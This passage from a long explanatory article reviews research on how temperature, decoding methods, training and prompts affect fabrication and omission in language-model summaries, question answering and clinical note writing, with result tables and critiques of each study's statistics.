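Comparing the runs with and without the source helped every model, but on news it helped GPT-Neo, the oldest, much more than the chat models. For Mistral, SARA added little to CAD and did slightly worse on WikiHow. FactKB was part of SARA's reward, which could favour SARA, although SARA scored 84.6 on CNN/DM with GPT-Neo without that reward. BERTScore precision, the other measure of consistency, barely changed for the chat models. On CNN/DM, Llama 2 Chat scored 88.1 with ordinary decoding, 87.9 with CAD and 88.1 with SARA.

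With GPT-Neo on CNN/DM and a fixed α, the FactKB score rose from 70.5 at α = 0 to 83.6 at α = 0.5, then fell to 73.9 at α = 1. A decoder that counters the model's expectations too strongly also suppresses knowledge the model needs to write well.

CAD requires the scores for every token, so developers can use it on open models but rarely on commercial ones. Researchers are still developing the idea in papers such as *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026).

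### Teaching the model what the slow decoder found

Wan and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping greedy decoding and changing the model. They used re-ranking or lookahead to write summaries of the training articles, then trained a fresh copy of BART-large on those summaries and the human ones. The new model could then use greedy decoding, which took about 0.5 seconds per summary.

On XSum, the ordinary model had a DAE error rate of 65.4% with greedy decoding. The rate was 58.8% for a model trained on the re-ranked summaries and 58.0% for one trained on the lookahead summaries. Wan and colleagues then repeated the re-ranking version, using each new model to write the training summaries for the next. The error rate fell with every round, to 54.0%, 50.7%, 47.8% and 45.9%.

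All of these models used greedy decoding, so the 19-point improvement came entirely from the change in their parameters. It is larger than any difference between greedy decoding and sampling in the same study. This evidence is weaker than the human ratings because DAE is an automatic metric and no one checked these summaries by hand. The summaries also overlapped less with XSum's human summaries, but those are a poor standard.

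### The same low temperature, very different error rates

Newer results show how much the model matters when the decoder is almost deterministic. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, had four open models summarise news articles and chat dialogues (SAMSum) at a temperature of 0.01 and a top-p of 0.7. GPT-4o marked every passage that the source did not support. The table shows the share of summaries with at least one marked passage.

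| Model | CNN/DM | SAMSum | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 64% | 83% | 70% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 55% | 52% | 56% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 22% | 30% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 17% | 30% | 25% |

The smallest model made errors in about three to four times as many summaries as the largest. That gap of 46 to 53 points is far larger than the 11 to 13 points that greedy decoding removed from BART's summaries. The comparison is rough, because the set doesn't contain the same number of summaries from each model, and Huang and colleagues describe the reliability of GPT-4o's marks as an open question. But many errors clearly remained at a near-zero temperature, even in the best of these models.

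### Training against marked errors

Huang and colleagues marked the errors so they could train the models to avoid them. Summaries are rarely wrong throughout, so the researchers penalised only the unsupported passages. They compared three ways of doing this with a baseline trained only on the faithful summaries.

The most reliable method, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty of −log(1 − p) for each marked token, where p is the model's probability for that token. If the model gives a wrong word a probability of 0.6, the penalty is 0.92. If training lowers the probability to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.11. This directly targets model-induced errors, because greedy decoding stops picking a wrong word once its probability falls far enough.

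Gradient ascent does something similar by running ordinary training in reverse on the marked tokens. Task vector negation trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones, then adds the first copy's weight changes to the original model and subtracts the second's.

The table shows average faithfulness scores from G-Eval, in which GPT-4o acts as the judge and 5 is the best score.

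| Model and collection | Faithful summaries only | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood training | Task vector negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, CNN/DM | 4.14 | 4.17 | 4.31 | 4.08 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SAMSum | 4.04 | 4.09 | 4.17 | 4.01 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, XSum | 3.88 | 3.84 | 4.10 | 3.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CNN/DM | 4.73 | 4.74 | 4.80 | 4.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SAMSum | 4.58 | 4.64 | 4.75 | 4.76 |
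| Llama 3.1 8B, XSum | 4.59 | 4.63 | 4.70 | 4.69 |

Unlikelihood training improved every score, while task vector negation helped the larger model and hurt the smaller one. Gradient ascent helped little, and with a larger penalty it left the model unable to write coherent text.

In one chat, Pam asks Robert to pick up some balloons, and Robert asks her to text him the store's address. The baseline model wrote a fluent sentence with the roles reversed, in which Robert would help by providing the address. After unlikelihood training, the model correctly wrote that Robert had asked for it.

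GPT-4o both marked the errors used in training and judged the results, so the models may partly have learned to write what GPT-4o rates highly. Scores from AlignScore, a separate classifier, also improved. For example, unlikelihood training raised the larger Llama's score on SAMSum from 0.900 to 0.918. BARTScore, a metric based on how probable one text is given another, often worsened. Huang and colleagues suspect that training to lower the probability of certain tokens makes BARTScore unsuitable here, and say the result casts doubt on BARTScore's assumption that probability is linked to faithfulness.

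The paper gives a temperature of 0.01 for the training summaries and gives no different setting for the test summaries. The baseline and the three methods differ only in their training.

### Training on softer probabilities

Ordinary training treats one next word as right and all others as wrong. If the training text continues "The student did well in" with "physics", the model learns to put all the probability on that word, although "maths" would be just as reasonable. Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, argue that this makes models overconfident and more prone to hallucination. They used distillation with soft labels, which trains a smaller model to match both the actual text and the probabilities a larger model gives to all the possible next words.

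The students trained on general instructions, not on summaries, and then summarised articles from CNN/DM and XSum. Nguyen and colleagues evaluated the ordinary and distilled versions with the same software but did not state the temperature. The table gives the models' scores on Vectara's HHEM classifier, with the teacher's influence at its strongest in each case.

| Student model | CNN/DM: ordinary | CNN/DM: distilled | XSum: ordinary | XSum: distilled |
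|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 86.3 | 87.7 | 73.8 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.5 | 93.8 | 79.2 | 80.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.3 | 92.5 | 76.0 | 77.6 |

The evidence for soft labels is weak. All six scores rose, but by 0.2 to 2.4 points, while the ordinary models' scores typically varied by about a point between training runs. A second measure, based on how much the model attends to the source as it writes, gave mixed results. It fell from 80.7 to 78.0 for Llama 3.1 on CNN/DM and rose from 71.6 to 73.6 for Qwen on XSum.

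Softer training may also help little under greedy decoding. If it only made a model less certain, without changing which word the model ranks first, the summary would be exactly the same. It can help only where the teacher's probabilities put a different word first.

One example suggests that this happens. When asked to summarise an article about the rugby player Josh Strauss joining Sale Sharks, the ordinary Qwen model left out the transfer and wrote a history of the club, including its founding year, colours and trophies, none of which were in the article. The distilled model reported the transfer and the player's kidney injury, although it also gave the contract length as two years, which the article doesn't state. Nguyen and colleagues count that detail as a helpful refinement, but by the standard of faithfulness it is a fabrication.

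### Removing half of the model

An older experiment changed the model more crudely, by pruning, which sets some of its parameters to zero so that it takes less computing power. Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, removed half of the parameters from five models, including three sizes of Llama 2, and compared their summaries with those of the original models. They used greedy decoding throughout to make the results easier to reproduce.

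The pruned models hallucinated less than the originals. Chrysostomou and colleagues compared them on three automatic metrics and five collections of news, legal and medical texts, and the pruned models had a significantly lower hallucination risk in 284 of 300 comparisons. The researchers suggest that pruning destroys some of the knowledge stored in a model's parameters, so the model relies more on the source. CAD has a similar effect because it subtracts what the model would predict without the source.

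People also compared pairs of summaries for 100 news articles and chose the one with more hallucinations, the one that left out more important information, and the one that repeated itself more. In each comparison, neither summary was clearly worse for the remaining articles, so the numbers are not error rates.

| Worse summary for | Llama 2 7B: original | Llama 2 7B: pruned | Mistral 7B: original | Mistral 7B: pruned |
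|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 31 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Omissions | 5 | 18 | 9 | 13 |
| Repetition | 0 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

Pruning made Llama 2 much more faithful, but also more likely to leave out something important. The pruned Mistral model was only slightly better on hallucinations and worse on everything else. Human judges also rated the original models' summaries closer in meaning to the source more often than the pruned models' (28 times to 21 for Llama 2, and 31 to 23 for Mistral).

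The pruned models probably hallucinated less partly because they copied more from the source. As Chrysostomou and colleagues removed more parameters, from 10% to 50%, the summaries generally shared more wording with the source, and the risk of hallucination fell. For Mistral, the correlation between shared wording and hallucination risk was as strong as −0.97.

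## Does temperature change how often current language models fabricate?

In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, greedy decoding removed a fifth of the faulty summaries on one news collection and three-fifths on another. Those models had a few hundred million parameters, and each had learned to summarise from a single collection. Some current models have a thousand times as many parameters, and developers also train them to follow instructions, which can make them assign higher probability to the words they choose, whether or not those words are correct. If a model already gives nearly all the probability to one word at each step, lowering the temperature removes little randomness.

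Since 2024, several research teams have given newer models the same inputs at different temperatures and counted the errors. Most tested tasks other than summarization, including answering questions about documents, copying a figure out of an abstract, rewriting a résumé, responding to a false statement and answering from memory. A temperature that reduces errors on one task may have no effect on another.

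### Questions about supplied documents

Roig, of the enterprise AI company Kamiwaza AI, published the largest of these tests in March 2026. Thirty-five open models, with 1 billion to 480 billion parameters, answered questions about sets of English documents. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0), and the study used 172 billion tokens in total.

Roig used a program to fill a database with made-up entities and facts, then turn the database into documents using templates instead of a language model. Because the correct answers were known in advance, a program could score the replies without human annotators or a model as judge.

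Some questions asked for a fact from one document, and others required the model to combine several documents. The rest were trap questions, which asked about something that appears nowhere in the documents or about a detail that a particular document leaves out. The correct reply to a trap question is that the documents don't contain the answer. Roig's fabrication rate is the share of trap questions that a model got wrong.

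With documents totalling 32,000 tokens, or about 24,000 English words, the best model, GLM 4.5, fabricated 1.2% of the time and the median model about 25%. These are each model's lowest rates at any temperature.

Answering the trap questions is like filling in a summary with fixed headings. If a hospital's template has a heading for allergies and the patient's record doesn't mention any, the model should write that the record has no allergy information. In an ordinary summary, the model doesn't have to address missing details, so it may invent them less often. Roig warns that fabrication rates and the effects of temperature may differ for summarisation.

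### How often temperature zero came out best

Roig compared the four temperatures in 90 configurations, each a combination of model, document length and chip type. The table shows how many times temperature zero gave the best result and how many times a higher temperature did.

| Measure | Zero best | A higher temperature best |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 | 36 |
| Combining several documents | 51 | 39 |
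| Finding a fact in one document | 42 | 48 |
| Fabrication rate (lowest is best) | 42 | 48 |

Roig concludes from the last row that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for the majority of models, and that the usual advice can therefore increase hallucination. The count doesn't support this, because it compares one temperature with the best of three others. If temperature made no difference and results varied only by chance, each of the four settings would have the lowest fabrication rate in about a quarter of the 90 configurations, which is 22 or 23. Zero had the lowest rate in 42, nearly twice as many. The other three settings shared the remaining 48, an average of 16 each, so a user who switched from zero to 0.7 would have no reason to expect fewer fabrications.

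The count therefore favours zero only mildly. At temperature zero a model's eight runs are nearly identical, so their average depends on a single set of answers. At higher temperatures the average covers eight different sets, and the averages for 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 probably lie close together. If they do, zero will usually be either best or worst. It could be best almost half the time and worst almost half the time without being better on average. Counting how often zero came last would settle this, but Roig's table doesn't include that count.

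Roig's 90 configurations also cover only 72 combinations of model and length: 35 models at 32,000 tokens, 26 at 128,000 and 11 at 200,000. The other 18 must be repeats on another chip, so they add less evidence than 18 new models would.

### How large the differences were

Most of the wins were small. For several models at 32,000 tokens, Roig gives the fabrication rate at temperature zero on two types of chip and the lowest rate at any temperature on any chip.

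| Model | Zero, Nvidia chip | Zero, AMD chip | Lowest at any setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 5.7% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| GLM 4.6 | 8.7% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 14.9% | 13.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22.8% | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.9% | 28.6% | 26.5% |

For two of the six models, no setting beat temperature zero on the AMD chip. For the other four, the lowest rate was between 0.4 and 2.1 points below the better of the two results at zero. Those gains are probably overestimates, because the last column shows the best of many results, some of which were low by luck. Roig's two identical servers differed by 2.4 points at temperature zero, which is more than any gain in the table.

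On Nvidia chips, DeepSeek V3.1's fabrication rate rose from 6.4% at temperature zero to 8.4% as the temperature increased. On AMD chips, it was 14.4% at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.7. Roig suspects that the AMD servers ran an older version of the software that serves the model. Since the rate didn't change, the software may also have failed to apply the temperature setting. At a setting of zero, the two groups of servers differed by eight percentage points, far more than the two-point change across temperatures on Nvidia chips.

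Overall accuracy, which covers all three kinds of question, varied a little more. At 32,000 tokens, the median gap between a model's accuracy at its best and worst temperatures was about 2 points. Some models were much more sensitive. The gap was 8.8 points for Llama 3.2 3B, and on questions that combined several documents it was 10.6 points for Qwen 2.5 32B. At 200,000 tokens, most gaps were below 2 points.

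### Endless loops on long documents

Temperature had a much clearer effect on endless loops. Loops were rare at 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B got stuck in a loop in 14.1% of replies at temperature zero, 10.6% at 0.4, 6.3% at 0.7 and 2.1% at 1.0. The 48-fold difference mentioned earlier comes from GLM 4.7 at 200,000 tokens, where the rate was 2.59% at zero and 0.05% at 1.0. Roig counted every reply that hit the length limit as a loop, so a few may have been long replies that weren't looping.

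Greedy decoding can't leave a loop once the repeated phrase has become the most probable continuation. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to repeating a phrase each time it finishes it. Greedy decoding repeats the phrase forever. Sampling at T = 1 has a 35% chance of repeating it at least ten more times, but only a 0.5% chance of repeating it at least 50 more times.

Roig recommends a temperature of 0.4 or 0.7 for reliability. But loops are easier to detect than fabrications. A program can recognise a loop by its length and rerun the request at a higher temperature, whereas an invented answer looks just like a correct one. A company that summarises long contracts could keep zero as its default and raise the temperature only for the documents that produce loops.

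### Copying a figure from an abstract

Extracting a number from a text is closer to faithful summarising, because the answer should come from the text. Windisch, Dennstädt and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Temperature on Extracting Information From Clinical Trial Publications*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at nine temperatures from 0 to 2. The models read 996 abstracts of randomised trials and reported how many people each trial had randomised. Two physicians had determined the correct numbers, using the full paper when the abstract was unclear, so a few of the models' errors may be due to information missing from the abstract.

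The table shows GPT-4o's results at six of the temperatures. The last column, the product of the other two, is the share of all abstracts for which the model returned a usable number within 1% of the correct one.

| Temperature | Usable number | Of those, within 1% | Right, of all abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 94.1% | 92.9% |
| 0.5 | 98.7% | 94.3% | 93.1% |
| 1.0 | 98.8% | 93.7% | 92.6% |
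| 1.5 | 98.7% | 93.4% | 92.2% |
| 1.75 | 95.6% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| 2.0 | 89.2% | 95.3% | 85.0% |

Between temperatures of 0 and 1.5, the share of right answers fell by 0.7 percentage points, or about seven abstracts out of 996. Above 1.5, the output started to become incoherent. One reply began with a number and continued with unrelated words and fragments from several languages. Accuracy among the usable replies rose slightly at 2.0. Windisch and colleagues suggest this may be because the harder abstracts were the ones that produced nonsense.

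The models also sorted 900 abstracts by whether they reported a randomised trial. GPT-4o found every trial at every temperature, but it also wrongly labelled 35 to 39 other abstracts as trials at each temperature up to 1.5. Windisch and colleagues report only totals, so the errors may not have been the same ones each time. Still, the steady number suggests that most of them came from the model rather than from random sampling.

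One proposal is to run the same request at several temperatures and send any outputs that disagree to a person. Like other comparisons of samples, this would miss an error that the model makes every time.

A long summary may not be as stable as the participant counts in these results, because a count is only a few tokens long and the decoder has few chances to sample a wrong token.

### Rewriting a résumé

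A small experiment suggests that the effect of temperature depends on the prompt. In *Grounded Optimization*, Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) had GPT-4.1-nano rewrite 25 invented résumés to suit job advertisements they had designed to provoke fabrication. For example, some advertisements asked for experience with Microsoft's cloud services when the applicant had used only Amazon's. A program then checked each rewritten résumé for cloud providers that the original didn't mention, technologies that didn't exist at the time of the job, missing bullet points, and changed company names or job titles.

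| Temperature | Errors per résumé, no safeguards | Errors per résumé, all safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.48 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 2.12 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 1.72 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 1.80 | 0.24 |

Errors were most common at temperature zero without safeguards, but least common there with safeguards, which included strict rules in the prompt. Both results fit the formula for how temperature changes the odds. When a job advertisement lists a skill, the model is likely to include it whether or not the applicant has it, and a low temperature makes a likely error more frequent. If the rules in the prompt make the faithful wording the most likely, a low temperature makes the model choose that wording more often.

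The evidence for this explanation is thin. Without safeguards, the number of errors varied so much from one résumé to another that the differences between temperatures could easily be due to chance. With safeguards, there were only three errors at temperature zero and six at 1.0. One safeguard used the same program that counted the errors, and it undid the cloud-service errors before the count, so those could never appear in the last column. This problem did not affect anachronisms, which rose with safeguards from one at temperature zero to four at 1.0. In one case, at 1.0 but not at zero, the model credited a bank analyst who had left the job in 2019 with using vector databases for semantic search, which Indukuri and Agrawal date to 2022.

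### Summaries at three temperatures

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* contains the test closest to everyday summarising. Liu and colleagues used greedy decoding for their main comparison of human and model summaries, then repeated part of it at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7, with a top-p of 0.95. The repeat used the same five models and 120 documents, 24 from each of their five collections. The table shows how often people preferred the human summary to the models' summaries, so a lower figure is better for the models.

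| Temperature | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Coherence | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 71% | 42% | 49% |
| 0.3 | 69% | 70% | 45% | 51% |
| 0.7 | 69% | 70% | 42% | 48% |

The models scored one point higher on faithfulness at temperature zero than at the higher settings, and one point lower on informativeness. With 120 documents, differences this small could easily be due to chance, and the test could also have missed a real effect of several points. The results therefore rule out a large average benefit from temperature zero, but not a modest one.

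Preferences also don't measure how many errors a summary contains. If a model's summary has three unsupported claims at temperature 0.7 and one at zero, a faithful human summary is preferred both times, so the preference doesn't change. Averaging over five models could hide a benefit for one of them. If a provider ignored the temperature setting, as Google now does for its newest models, its model's summaries would not have differed between settings.

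Temperature may have a stronger effect on overbroad claims than on fabrication, since a separate experiment on science summaries found fewer of them at temperature zero. The section on lost qualifiers covers that experiment.

### Falsehoods already in the prompt

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) instead tested models on inputs that already contained a false statement. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, they wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one made-up laboratory test, physical sign or disease. Six models responded to each case with default settings, with a cautionary prompt, and at temperature zero, for a total of 5,400 responses.

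The average hallucination rate was 66% with the default settings and 44% with the cautionary prompt. Temperature zero gave no significant improvement. Each condition had 1,800 responses, so a drop of about five points would probably have been significant, but one or two points could have been missed.

HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives some of the made-up details, including a blood test for "serum neurostatin" and a condition called Helkand Disease. One response described this nonexistent disease as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea and poor absorption of food.

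The study's definition of hallucination differs from unfaithfulness. According to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025), Omar and colleagues counted any response that endorsed the made-up detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. A response passed if it expressed doubt, flagged the detail or avoided mentioning it. Suppose a model has to summarise a referral letter that contains the sentence "Serum neurostatin was raised". By the standard of faithfulness, these would be the verdicts:

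| Summary | Faithful to the letter? | Counted as a hallucination in the study? |
|---|---|---|
| "Serum neurostatin was raised." | Yes | Yes |
| "Serum neurostatin was raised, which suggests nerve damage." | No, the letter doesn't mention nerve damage | Yes |
| No mention of the test | Yes, but with an omission | No |

The study's 66% figure therefore can't show how often a model adds unsupported details to a summary. The study does show that a low temperature doesn't protect against a false premise. When a prompt mentions a made-up disease, an explanation of that disease becomes a probable continuation, and lowering the temperature favours probable continuations.

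Omar also led later work on this problem. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a set of test cases that hospitals can use to measure how often a model passes on a lie. A summariser perfectly faithful to its source would score badly, because it would pass on every falsehood in the document. A hospital that wants a model to be faithful and also to avoid passing on falsehoods needs to test for each separately.

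### Answers without a document

*HalluHard* tested models without supplying any document. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and another model asks two follow-up questions after each. For the first three subjects, models had to cite a source for every factual claim. A judge based on GPT-5-mini then looked up the sources and counted a claim as hallucinated if its source didn't exist or didn't support it. For programming, the judge looked for invented packages and functions in the whole response.

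The researchers ran two models at more than one temperature. The table shows the average hallucination rate over the four subjects.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.6 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 77.1% | 77.2% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | not tested | 59.6% |

Fabrication rates changed more within single subjects, but in no consistent direction. On legal cases, GLM-4.7's rate was 67.7% at temperature zero, 64.6% at 0.6 and 69.4% at 1. Claude Opus 4.5's rate was slightly lower at 1 than at zero on research questions (82.2% against 84.0%) and slightly higher on legal cases (46.1% against 44.8%).

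Temperature can affect individual claims even when the average fabrication rate stays flat. As the earlier calculation with summaries A and B showed, greedy decoding can remove some errors and make others certain, and the two effects can cancel out in the average.

This test is the least relevant to summaries because the models had to recall their facts and sources, while a model writing a summary has the source in front of it. The test shows that removing randomness doesn't help a model that lacks the information.

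### Model, length and prompt matter more

Several of these studies also changed something other than the temperature, so readers can compare the two effects on the same task.

| Study and measure | Effect of temperature | Effect of another change |
|---|---|---|
| Roig: overall accuracy | About 2 points for the median model | 72 points between the best and worst models |
| Windisch and colleagues: abstracts wrongly labelled, out of 900 | 35 to 39 with GPT-4o at any temperature up to 1.5 | 72 to 77 with GPT-4o mini |
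| Liu and colleagues: preference for the human summary on faithfulness | 1 point | 6 points between a detailed prompt and a one-sentence prompt |
| Omar and colleagues: hallucination rate | No significant change | 22 points lower with a cautionary prompt |
| *HalluHard*: hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 points | 29.8 points lower with web search |

The comparison in the Roig row somewhat exaggerates the effect of model choice relative to temperature, because the worst model has only 1 billion parameters and few people would use it for this work. Among the ten most accurate models, overall accuracy still varied by about nine points, from 88.5% to 97.4%, and fabrication rates ranged from 1.9% to 23.6%. Choosing among good models therefore still matters several times more than choosing a temperature.

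A model's size and its skill at finding facts are poor predictors of how often it fabricates. In Roig's tests, Llama 3.1 70B found the right fact in a document about 90% of the time and GLM 4.5 Air about 91%, but on trap questions Llama fabricated an answer 49.5% of the time and GLM 3.4%. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters fabricated about as often (26.5%) as a Qwen model with 4 billion (25.3%). Roig infers that resistance to fabrication comes from how developers train a model, but didn't study training. In *HalluHard*, however, larger models erred less often than smaller ones from the same family, with rates of 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5.

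Longer documents usually led to more fabrication, and for some models the increase was enormous.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.8% | 22.1% | 33.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |

These are each model's lowest rates at any temperature, so GLM 4.6 did no better on the longest documents at any other temperature Roig tried. On short documents alone, it would have ranked level with Qwen3 Next. A few weak models fabricated less as the documents got longer, but most of them also answered fewer questions correctly.

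Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in summaries of science texts. They divided the texts into three equal groups by length and compared the faithfulness ratings of human and model summaries on the five-point scale. The human summaries scored 0.26 points higher for the shortest texts and 0.57 points higher for the longest.

Prompts are the easiest thing to change. Omar and colleagues' one-line reminder that the input might be inaccurate lowered GPT-4o's hallucination rate from 53% to 23%. That reminder is unsuitable for a summariser, because a model that doubts its source may correct or drop what the source says. An instruction to add nothing would suit a summary better. Indukuri and Agrawal tested rules of that kind at temperature zero, without the other safeguards, and errors in the 25 résumés fell from 62 to none. They caution that the result probably doesn't hold for weaker models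 or higher temperatures.

Liu and colleagues tried two other prompts at temperature zero. Having the models list the most important claims and the evidence for them before writing the summary lowered the preference for the human summaries on faithfulness from 68% to 65%. Having them check a draft against the source and revise it lowered the preference to 64%. Liu and colleagues suspect that models remove doubtful content when they revise, which sometimes reduces coverage. Both gains are small enough to be chance, but they are larger than the one-point difference between temperatures.

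Web search made the largest difference in *HalluHard*, because the models could read sources instead of recalling them. On research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 cited sources that didn't exist or didn't match in 38.6% of cases without search and 7.0% with it. But having a source in the prompt didn't guarantee that claims were faithful to it. Even with search, 29.5% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims had no support in the source it cited, and the figure was 51.6% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on. This may be partly because many papers are available only as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from a link.

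Some developers use a low temperature as one safeguard among several. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a system that writes short notes about hospital patients from bedside measurements. Its developers set the temperature to 0.2 for consistency, put every number the note should mention into the prompt, and tell the model to add nothing else. A filter then rejects any note containing a number it can't trace to the prompt. The filter works the same way at every temperature, but the developers acknowledge that it limits only fabrication. A note that copies a patient's heart rate correctly but misinterprets it would still get through.

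## Do omissions survive deterministic decoding?

A program can reject a hospital note with a number that isn't in the patient's record, but it can catch a missing number only if someone has specified which numbers the note needs. Omissions are therefore harder to detect than fabrications, and there is less reason to expect a low temperature to prevent them.

A fabrication contains at least one wrong token, where the decoder could have picked a better one, but a summary can omit information without containing any wrong tokens. The inhaler summary, for example, ends with "but not attacks" and never mentions the two participants who left with a racing heartbeat.

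Suppose that after "attacks", the model has a 60% probability of ending the summary and a 40% probability of adding a sentence about the two participants. The side effect is then missing from 60% of summaries at T = 1, 69% at T = 0.5 and all of them under greedy decoding. If the probability of ending were only 30%, greedy decoding would always include the side effect. Greedy decoding therefore prevents an omission only if the model already gives a higher probability to mentioning the fact than to leaving it out. In the extreme case, a model's most probable text is empty and omits everything in the source.

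A length limit makes some omissions unavoidable. If a reader needs eight facts and the summary has room for five, three will be missing, and temperature affects only which three. Suppose the model is equally likely to choose any five of the eight when sampling. Each fact is then missing from 37.5% of the summaries, but the chance that it is missing from ten summaries in a row is only about one in 18,000. Someone who read all ten would almost certainly see all eight facts. With greedy decoding, the same three facts are missing every time, so rerunning the model doesn't reveal them.

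A fact's position in a long source can also affect whether a summary includes it. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that researchers tested six models on product reviews, interviews and news, measuring over-reliance on text near the beginning, hallucinations and changes in sentiment. People who read the models' summaries of product reviews said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for people who read the original reviews. The researchers attributed the difference to changes in framing. Leaving out complaints near the end of a review is one way to change its framing without writing anything false. If a model's probabilities favour early text, greedy decoding will follow that bias every time.

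### How researchers count missing facts

To find omissions, a person usually lists the facts that a summary of the source should contain, and a second person or a program checks which of them are present. For the inhaler report, the list might have four entries: who took part and for how long, the fall in coughing, the lack of effect on attacks, and the two people who left.

| Summary | Key facts present | Unsupported claims |
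|---|---|---|
| The new inhaler reduced night-time coughing. | 1 of 4 | 0 |
| In adults with mild asthma, the inhaler reduced night-time coughing over eight weeks but not attacks. | 3 of 4 | 0 |
| In adults with mild asthma, the inhaler reduced night-time coughing over eight weeks but not attacks. Two participants left with a racing heartbeat, which stopped once they gave up the drug. | 4 of 4 | 1 |

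A faithfulness metric would rank the first two summaries equally and the third last, although only the third mentions the side effect. A single score that combines faithfulness and completeness can also mislead. *Focus On Facts* (2026) tested this with models that represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, which lets a program measure how similar two texts are. One version was trained further to treat texts as similar only when nearly all their facts matched. On 1,600 summaries of news articles, the correlation between the similarity scores and experts' ratings of consistency was 0.21 for the original model and 0.02 for the retrained one. The paper suggests that the retrained model may penalise faithful summaries for leaving facts out, as summaries are supposed to do.

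Which facts are key depends on the reader. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the inhaler needs the side effect, while a statistician might care more about the 212 participants. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of instructions for patients leaving hospital, counts a missing detail as an omission only if it was in the reference text and the patient needed it for safe and effective care. The study gives examples of omissions but no rate, because the researchers found them too difficult to label reliably.

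*OmitEHR* (2026) automates the list for hospital records. Its program compares past records with the summaries clinicians wrote, noting whether each sentence of a record is absent from the summary, indirectly reflected in it or directly stated. From this it learns to predict a sentence's salience, the probability that a clinician would include its content. For a new patient, it picks the K most salient sentences in the record and shows the reviewer any that the model's summary doesn't cover. If K is 50 and the summary covers 42 of those sentences, the reviewer has eight to check. A larger K catches more omissions but takes more of the reviewer's time.

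This method works at any temperature because it checks the finished summary. Its weakness is that it learns from clinicians' habits. If they usually left a certain side effect out of their summaries, the program would learn to treat it as unimportant.

### Clinical notes at temperature zero

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of primary care consultations. The researchers ran 18 experiments on 25 transcripts each, mostly to compare prompts and workflows. They set the temperature to 0 and fixed the random seed.

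Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled any disagreements. A sentence in the note counted as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it. A clinically relevant sentence in the transcript counted as an omission if it was missing from the note. Either error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
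|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of the errors) | 286 (16.7% of the errors) |
| Errors per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The two percentages have different denominators, so the ratio between them means little. The 3.45% is a share of all transcript sentences, including any small talk that doesn't belong in a note. If only half of the sentences were clinically relevant, 6.9% of the relevant ones would be missing.

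In the notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, omissions were about nine times as common as hallucinations, and major omissions were more than three times as common as major hallucinations. They conclude that hallucinations are more likely to cause harm, because a much larger share of them were major. That is true of a single error, but a clinic that checked only for hallucinations would miss most of the errors that could affect a patient's care.

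The prompt had a large effect on omissions, even though the model, temperature and seed stayed the same.

| Prompt or method, 25 notes each | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Note with a template and style preferences | 24 | 114 |
| Revised template and more detailed style rules | 10 | 74 |
| Extracting a list of facts first, then writing the note | 47 | 188 |
| Note as structured data, first version | 61 | 130 |
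| Note as structured data, final version | 0 | 54 |

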